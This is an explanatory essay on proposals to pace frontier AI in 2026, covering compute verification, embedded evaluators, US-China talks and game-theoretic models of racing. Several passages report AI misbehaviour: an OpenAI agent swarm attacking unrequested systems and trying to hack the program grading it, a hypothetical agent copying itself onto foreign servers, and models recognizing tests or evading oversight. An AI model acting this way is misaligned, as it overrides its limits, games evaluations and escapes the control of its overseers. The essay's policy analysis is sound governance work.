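It might be hard to tell that AI had crossed the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tests abilities that could speed up AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure. A company that did not want a pause could dispute the test for weeks. The decision might be quicker if a panel of experts voted on the available evidence, much as the WHO's emergency committee does.

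### From the June appeal to Amodei's ladder

AI companies began to discuss slowing down in 2026. In June, *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic's institute, warned that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. By then, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025.

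According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the institute proposed a pause only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together, under effective verification, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. The analysis concludes that both the United States and China would have to take part.

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,386 signatures by September. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances, short of stopping it. The petition asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make pacing possible, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. According to one comment published with it, "a bad implementation can make things worse."

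Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

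Amodei proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators in each company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. For the third step, he described four levels of ambition, which *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists from easiest to hardest. Inspectors would need to see more at each level than at the one before.

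| Level | What governments would agree to | What they would need to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow bans | No use of AI for obviously dangerous purposes, such as making biological weapons | Whether models refuse to help, and what secret weapons programs are doing |
| Tests before release | Checks for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body | Models that companies have not yet released |
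| A speed limit | A slower pace of recursive self-improvement | How companies use AI in their own research |
| Full pacing, or even a pause | A substantial limit on the overall rate of progress | All large-scale training and much of the research |

Governments could sign a narrow ban immediately, but members might ignore it, as the Soviet Union ignored the Biological Weapons Convention after joining. When China's leader visited Washington that month, the two governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a more modest step than any of the four levels.

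Tests before release would build on rules that Amodei suggested for the United States in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to BestHub, the rules would require outside testing of models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer also earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a dangerous model. The financial thresholds would spare small companies the expense of testing, but they would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

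Amodei based the speed limit on Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. On November 30, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed American legislation that would include a speed limit. Parekh's newsletter post on the essay, *AI* (2026), describes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic would start with 14 days, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

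In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer absurdly small. He supposes that Anthropic's models would reach an extremely dangerous level of capability six generations after full recursive self-improvement begins. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by only 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months. The actual delays would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and only the longer waits would come close to providing that much time.

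Amodei does not want to take the top step on his own ladder of measures. He wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so its supporters can promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver. A waiting period is at least a specific proposal, so its merits can be debated.

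### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly endorsed Amodei's September essay, and their support made some people suspicious. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said it would "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set both the safety standards and the speed limit. Amodei also wanted the government to exempt this cooperation from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back.

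Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the AI industry cannot be trusted to restrain itself. He grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

These objections apply more to some rules than to others. A required wait after each model that advances the frontier would mostly slow whoever is ahead, so it would help Cohere catch up. Standards that the leaders write together are much more dangerous for competition, because the leaders could choose tests that only a rich company can afford. A halt would leave the current leaders with the best models anyone could legally sell. A government that wanted to slow AI without protecting the leaders could write the limits itself, apply them only to the largest developers and refuse the antitrust exemption. Altman said that OpenAI did not need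 such an exemption before addressing safety.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has enough of a lead in AI compute to slow down, with about nine times as much as China. But Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

### How much a cheat would have to hide

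A cheat would have to hide enough chips to do the training and enough electricity to run them. Suppose that an H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second, about half its top speed at low precision, and needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. A training run that lasts three months would then need roughly this much:

| Size of the run | H100 chips | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 operations (the draft treaty's ban) | 130 | 0.2 megawatts |
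| 10^25 operations | 1,300 | 2 megawatts |
| 10^26 operations | 13,000 | 18 megawatts |

### Counting chips

Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could register new ones as they left the factory. Scher and colleagues want to track down existing chips as well. A hidden stock is dangerous because of its absolute size, whatever its share of the total. This counts against the suggestion, made by others, that old chips will soon stop mattering because new ones will heavily outnumber them. Governments could not rely on owners to come forward, since some would refuse, and China and the United States would each suspect the other of holding chips back.

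No worldwide register of AI chips exists. Manufacturers have sales records, and the United States restricts chip exports to China, though smugglers have evaded the restrictions. Amodei wants Congress to pass a chip security bill meant to make exported chips easier to locate, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Even a count accurate to 1 percent could miss nearly 11,000 of America's roughly 1.08 million H100 equivalents. Those chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about three and a half months, or carry out more than 80 runs of 10^24 at the same time. The IAEA has a similar problem at large plutonium plants.

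### Finding data centers

Inspectors also need to know where the chips are. To find them, Scher and colleagues would combine company reports, supply records, electricity use, satellite images and other public information, whistleblower tips, and inspections of suspicious sites. Intelligence agencies can already use most of these methods, but no treaty gives anyone the right to visit a suspected data center in another country.

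The largest sites are easy to find. An 18-megawatt data center needs a large power connection and a lot of cooling equipment, and companies are now building sites many times larger. But a site with 130 chips would use no more power than a large office building, and its owner could put it inside one. A country could also place a secret data center next to a steelworks or on a military base, where heavy power use would attract little attention. Scher and colleagues think large secret government sites probably don't exist yet, and they expect finding data centers to get harder if governments start to build them.

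### Checking what a training run did

Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to determine what they are being used for. The same hardware can train a new model or run an existing one to answer customers' questions. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually distinguish the two uses automatically. These devices are at an early stage, so human inspectors would need continuous physical access at first.

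Logs would be a less intrusive way to check compliance. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company record every job it runs, including its duration, chip type, user, model and data. The company would weight the chips by speed, sort the jobs into those that improve AI capabilities and those that don't, and publish the totals. In the paper's example, a company that isn't pacing devotes 66 percent of its compute to improving capabilities. With pacing, that share falls to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers.

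A company could cheat by recording a training job as customer service, or by describing research on new capabilities as safety work. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method is not robust against a determined cheat. They think extra audits could limit the error to about 6 percent.

If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, it would be good enough for pacing. A company that reported 20 percent might be using 26 percent, which is still far below 66. But it would be far from good enough for a halt, because a company with a million H100s could hide 60,000 of them within that margin and finish a run of 10^26 operations in under three weeks.

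Companies have begun to publish some of this information voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its compute. Outsiders cannot check these figures without access to the company's records.

### Why a fixed limit on compute wears out

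The hardest technical problem is that training methods keep improving, so a fixed limit on computation would allow more capable models each year even if nobody cheated. Scher and colleagues assume that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that training becomes about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, after two years a developer could stay within the limit and reach a capability that once needed about 36 times (6 × 6) as much computation.

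The next table applies both rates to the draft treaty's limits. It converts each year's training into the number of operations the same result would have needed with the methods available when the treaty was signed. The last column shows what someone could achieve by running 16 H100s, the most the treaty allows outside monitored sites, for a year.

| Years after signing | A run of 10^24, at threefold progress | A run of 10^24, at sixfold progress | 16 chips for a year, at sixfold progress |
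| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

These numbers became more worrying on December 4, 2026, when Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high. If progress were sixfold each year, a legal run of 10^24 operations three years after signing would be worth more than 10^26 operations at the time of signing. So would a year-long run on 16 unmonitored chips, although that run would still be illegal without approval.

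To keep up, the coalition would have to divide its limits by 36 within two years. The ban would then start at about 2.8 × 10^22 operations, and the limit of 16 chips would fall to less than one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous and governments would have to monitor them. Progress can also be sudden. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

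That is why they want to restrict research. Their treaty would also slow progress indirectly, because researchers usually test new methods on large numbers of chips, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Sixfold progress is therefore a pessimistic assumption if large experiments stopped, though it is realistic under a treaty that limited compute without restricting research.

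The disclosure also affects milder plans. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says it is bad news for most agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Some of those plans assume that governments can monitor every group of chips large enough to matter, which may already be ceasing to be true. A reply points out that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, so the most capable ones may have needed more compute. But 10^26 is only a tenth of the limit in Forethought's Intelsat design, so Anthropic could train most of its 2026 models without asking permission.

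An alternative is to limit the result of training. Pretraining, the first stage, teaches a model to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly the model predicts. Researchers often express this as perplexity; a model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on levels of loss and not go below each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A better algorithm would bring a company to the limit sooner, so algorithmic progress would not weaken this limit in the same way.

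Kaplan is interested in the idea and published Anthropic's own figures in response, but he warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A limit on loss would not cover the second stage of training, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stop at the agreed loss and then make the model much more capable. Everyone would also have to measure loss on the same text, because some texts are easier to predict than others. Satellites can't detect loss as they can chips, so somebody would have to go into the company to measure it.

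### Putting evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outside evaluators need to be inside the company before a model is finished. A dangerous model may do the most harm while the company is using it internally, long before release. Safety also depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. A finished model may also recognize that it is being tested.

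Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR are working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Altman has promised similar access at OpenAI. AI companies have also pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

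The first results show the value and limits of this access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. No outsider could have established that from public tests. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could say that evidence was missing and which conclusions depended on it, so readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on METR's word.

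Companies could still hide a lot. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a second team of evaluators, acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. There is also no settled way to pay for their work. A company might show evaluators one project and not mention another, and six people would struggle to notice the omission.

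The main objection is that evaluators have access only because the company allows it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and that no such penalties back METR's work.

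Amodei seems to accept part of this criticism, since his proposed legislation would make embedded evaluators compulsory. A law could also stop a company from choosing or dismissing its own evaluators, give the evaluators a right to see every large training run, and let a regulator rather than the company decide what to remove from their reports. Without such rules, embedded evaluators will probably work best at the companies that need the least oversight.

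An international treaty would also require the United States and China to believe evaluators' reports about each other's companies. China has little reason to trust an American nonprofit, and American companies would be unlikely to give Chinese inspectors access to their offices and computer systems. The two countries might agree on sealed devices that transmitted only a few numbers, such as the number of operations used in a training run or the loss of the finished model. They would first have to design devices that both could inspect and neither could secretly alter, even though the host country would have long periods of unsupervised access to them.

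## The United States and China in 2026: what stands in the way of agreement

Any treaty that limits frontier AI needs both the United States and China. Their presidents met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. By early December, the two governments had agreed to keep talking about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. They had not agreed to limit what companies may build.

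AI was only a small part of this diplomacy at first. The Board of Trade that came out of the May summit covers "non-sensitive" goods, and the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concluded that the board appeared to exclude AI and advanced chips.

### Companies asked for a slowdown and both governments refused

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee, quit Anthropic and warned that companies were racing to build AI that improves itself. On September 12, Amodei published his proposal for a speed limit. Altman asked the American government to help coordinate a slowdown and suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

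Neither government was interested in an AI slowdown. Trump wrote on September 14 that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). He also telephoned Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage and put him on speaker. "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress," Trump told the audience. The same day, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would get in the way of sound global governance.

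At home, the White House settled for a mainly self-regulatory agreement with AI executives, whose companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, also put the responsibility on the companies. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026), he blamed OpenAI's management rather than a swarm of agents for the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

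Each laboratory could slow down alone, but it would lose ground to the others, which is presumably why Altman wanted the government's help. The agreement with executives also does little to reassure China. Chinese officials cannot check what an American company shows its auditors, and a company that mostly polices itself can change its mind.

### What China says it wants

Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He wanted them to continue their dialogue on AI, jointly prevent its misuse and keep it under human control, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). His remark about guarding against each other was probably a complaint about American chip restrictions.

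China set out its wider position in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative supports UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI, and calls for testing based on levels of risk and a greater voice for developing countries. It opposes "exclusive groups" and attempts to cut countries off from the AI supply chain. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither proposal includes a limit on how fast AI may advance.

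Many people in China suspect that American calls for a slowdown are an attempt to stay ahead. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong whom Forlini interviewed, called Amodei's essay "self-serving editorializing" from a company whose lead was shrinking. The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei asks China to slow down while arguing that the United States should not sell it advanced chips, but he may still be right about the danger.

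Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told Forlini that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models. But Triolo thought any agreement was still a long way off, because the two governments had not settled even basic questions such as which models to test and what role the state should play.

### A dialogue and a channel for incidents

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The two governments discussed it again in New York on September 20, 2026, a few days before Xi's state visit. This was the first time AI was part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks.

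Trump and Xi held talks at the White House on September 24. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a communication channel for AI incidents and a China-U.S. AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the dialogue's next exchange in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

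The American list of outcomes was much the same but used a different term for the technology. Trump prefers to call all AI, however capable, "super intelligence", or SI, because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use his term. The Chinese list, however, uses only the term AI. The difference is harmless in a press release but could cause trouble in a treaty, where a rule about superintelligence would have to define which systems it covered.

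More importantly, nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough to report through the channel or what a notification would contain, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In mid-November, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). For now, it amounts to an open line between Bessent and He, with no permanent technical staff, according to Yang (2026) in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*.

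Suppose a Chinese company finds on a Saturday night that one of its agents has copied itself onto servers in Virginia. The company has to tell the government, an official has to judge whether the incident is serious, and He Lifeng's office has to reach Scott Bessent's. The Treasury then has to find someone who knows how to trace the copies. No rule sets a deadline, so anyone along the way could wait for more information. The asteroid network's 1 percent threshold is meant to prevent that kind of delay.

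Even so, the channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an AI agent from a Chinese company attacked an American power grid without anyone's orders, American officials might take it for an act of war. A prompt call would give them another explanation, though they would have to decide whether to believe it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites analysts who saw no major breakthrough at the summit but thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

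### What happened in Shenzhen

Before the November meeting, Bessent described plans that went beyond the channel. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of the technology, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On November 16, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions also covered data centers in other countries where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

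At the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and repeated that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced an agreement on military AI that he considered one of the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

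The first promise would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the decision to start a campaign. Neither includes a way to check compliance, and a person who approves a computer's recommendations without reading them would arguably satisfy both. The principle still goes further than the one Xi and President Biden agreed to in November 2024, which concerned only the use of nuclear weapons.

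*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, describes a broader agreement on safety but does not specify the guardrails. Xinhua's account does not mention them, so it would be unwise to assume they are substantial.

It is also unclear whether officials held the separate round of dialogue they had promised for November. Xinhua does not mention one. A photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a November 24 commentary by Gilad Abiri, still describes the next round as scheduled for that month. The leaders did discuss AI, but neither government announced a test, a threshold or a limit.

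### Why a small lead is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, offers a simple model of why governments in this position might take risks that neither wants. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 − s, and a disaster ruins everyone.

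The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, a quantity called enmity (e). Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe victory by a rival is worth 1 − e. At full enmity (e = 1), a team considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the other team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − d, for a payoff of almost s − d. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s × (1 − e). The second team does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than d/e, so d/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken.

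With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6, which cuts the chance of disaster to 40 percent.

This gives some support to Bessent's view that American laboratories need to keep their lead, since a leader that is further ahead can be more careful. But the measures that protect a lead can also increase enmity. If new chip restrictions raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.35 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.7, the safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. The model also assumes that the leader uses its whole lead for safety, which Trump has shown little sign of wanting to do.

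In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows how far behind it is can work out how much safety it has to give up. Teams in the model cannot make agreements, so the result is not an argument against inspections. But it suggests that the two governments should be more careful about revealing who is ahead than about sharing news of accidents.

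### When restraint becomes stable

A version with only two choices shows what an agreement has to overcome. Suppose each country can either be careful or race. Winning safely is worth 100, coming second to a safe winner is worth 20, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If the countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins. A careful winner never causes a catastrophe, but a winner that raced might. The average payoffs are:

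| Choices | Racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe | Racing carries a 50% risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both are careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| One races, the other is careful | 80 for the racer, 16 for the other | 50 for the racer, 10 for the other |
| Both race | 48 each | 30 each |

When the risk is 20 percent, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing raises its payoff from 60 to 80 if the rival is careful, and from 16 to 48 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 48 each, although each would get 60 if both were careful.

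When the risk is 50 percent, a country that breaks the agreement gets 50, less than the 60 it would get from being careful, so restraint is stable. The change happens at a risk of 40 percent, where the two payoffs are equal. But mutual racing also remains stable, because a country that expects its rival to race gets 30 by racing and 10 by holding back. A greater danger makes an agreement possible, but each side still needs good evidence that the other is keeping to it.

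The two governments' decisions depend on how large they believe the risk is. If Trump and Xi think the danger is well below 40 percent, a true risk of 50 percent will not restrain them. Better evidence about AI could therefore change their behavior even if it came from a panel with no power to make rules.

Making second place less bad would also help. If second place were worth 60 instead of 20, mutual restraint would be worth 80 to each side and would become stable at a risk of 20 percent. This is part of the appeal of the joint American and Chinese laboratory, which would give both countries the same model.

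### Shared warning signs

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two governments can reach an agreement without trust. In her view, they will not agree on privacy, censorship or military uses, but neither gains from an AI that copies itself, evades oversight or helps someone cause a biological catastrophe. She proposes that they negotiate when to slow or stop AI development rather than how fast to proceed.

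They would agree in advance on early warning signs, and on which kinds of development would then slow or pause until safeguards caught up. Her examples include:

- a rapid increase in how much AI research AI does by itself
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual growth in the use of compute
- changes that make it much harder for humans to see what AI systems are doing

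Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance makes strategic sense. The payoff table can be used to estimate roughly how much detection that takes. Suppose racing carries a 20 percent risk, and whenever inspectors catch one country cheating, the other starts racing in time to draw level. The cheating country then gets a payoff of 48 if caught and 80 if not. Compliance becomes the better choice once inspectors catch cheating about 63 percent of the time. They would need to catch it more often if the cheating country could keep a head start.

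The diplomacy of 2026 supports the first half of her argument. Bessent wants a shared understanding of the main risks, including agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups. Xi speaks of misuse and loss of human control. Their lists overlap a good deal, even though the two governments agree on little else.

The second half has much less support, because neither government has accepted a brake. METR's finding that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's progress looks a lot like the first sign on Wagman's list, but it did not oblige any government to act. Chinese officials also could not have judged the finding for themselves, because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence.

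Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. The task force publicly lists countries with weak controls, and banks then treat those countries' customers with more suspicion. This works well on small economies that depend on foreign banks. Being listed would put much less pressure on the United States or China, either of which could retaliate.

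Abiri's commentary proposes that the dialogue turn next to a more limited subject, the rules developers must follow before they release a system. Each government could enforce these rules on its own companies, and the other government could at least test the systems those companies released. Neither check would cover a model that a company used only internally.

### Second place and trade pressure

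Goldstein and Salib, who proposed the joint laboratory, are less confident that a shared fear of catastrophe is enough. They think the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get China into a pacing deal, and that the deal must not lock China into second place.

Changing the earlier example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose careful development would give China a 10 percent chance of winning, while a race would give it 40 percent, because taking more risks can partly make up for having fewer chips. If the race carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, an agreement on mutual restraint is worth 28 to China, compared with about 42 for a race. The same agreement is worth 92 to the United States, compared with about 54 for a race. American leaders might sincerely believe the agreement would benefit the whole world, while Chinese leaders would have good reason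 to reject it.

A trade threat could close the gap if China would lose more than about 14 points by refusing the deal. It could also help enforce an agreement between equals. If a cheat who was caught lost another 20 points in trade, inspectors would need to catch only about 38 percent of cheats instead of 63 percent.

George Chen, a consultant at the Asia Group, told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power and will not seek American permission to speed up or slow down its development. In 2026, China has also ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under license, as it tries to build its own. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States will be able to use chip restrictions to put pressure on China for some time, but doing so also gives China a reason to catch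 up.

A threat works only if the other side can avoid the punishment by agreeing. Nobody has offered to relax the November chip restrictions in return for Chinese restraint on AI, so they slow China down whether or not it cooperates and give it no reason to sign an agreement. An American president who restricted trade would also have to expect China to do the same. After the September summit, the White House was still trying to get China to restore shipments of rare earths and other critical minerals.

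### Modest steps

A week before the September summit, Julian Gewirtz and Matt Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down but they still have plenty to talk about". Of the three diagnoses, theirs has so far come closest to describing what happened. The presidents agreed on a dialogue, a channel and a principle about military decisions, none of which limits what companies can train.

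For the same reason, these steps barely change the payoffs, since a government that warns its rival about accidents can go on racing. But officials who had exchanged testing methods would be better able to agree on a warning sign later, and a channel that had handled a few small incidents well would make a report of a large one more believable. An agreement like Wagman's would need both an agreed warning sign and believable reports.

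Yang thinks the hotline is the wrong template for most AI risks. Only a few states have nuclear weapons, and they keep them in known places under clear chains of command, whereas AI models spread. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use many companies' models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February to a majority in September. An incident could start with a user in Brazil who runs a Chinese model on American servers, and someone other than Bessent or He might hear of it first. Yang would prefer an early-warning system closer to those for disease.

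Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. There they could list a few incidents that each side must report within a day, which would make the channel much more useful without slowing anyone down. An AI agent copying itself to computers in another country would be a good first entry, because either government could report it without admitting that it was behind.
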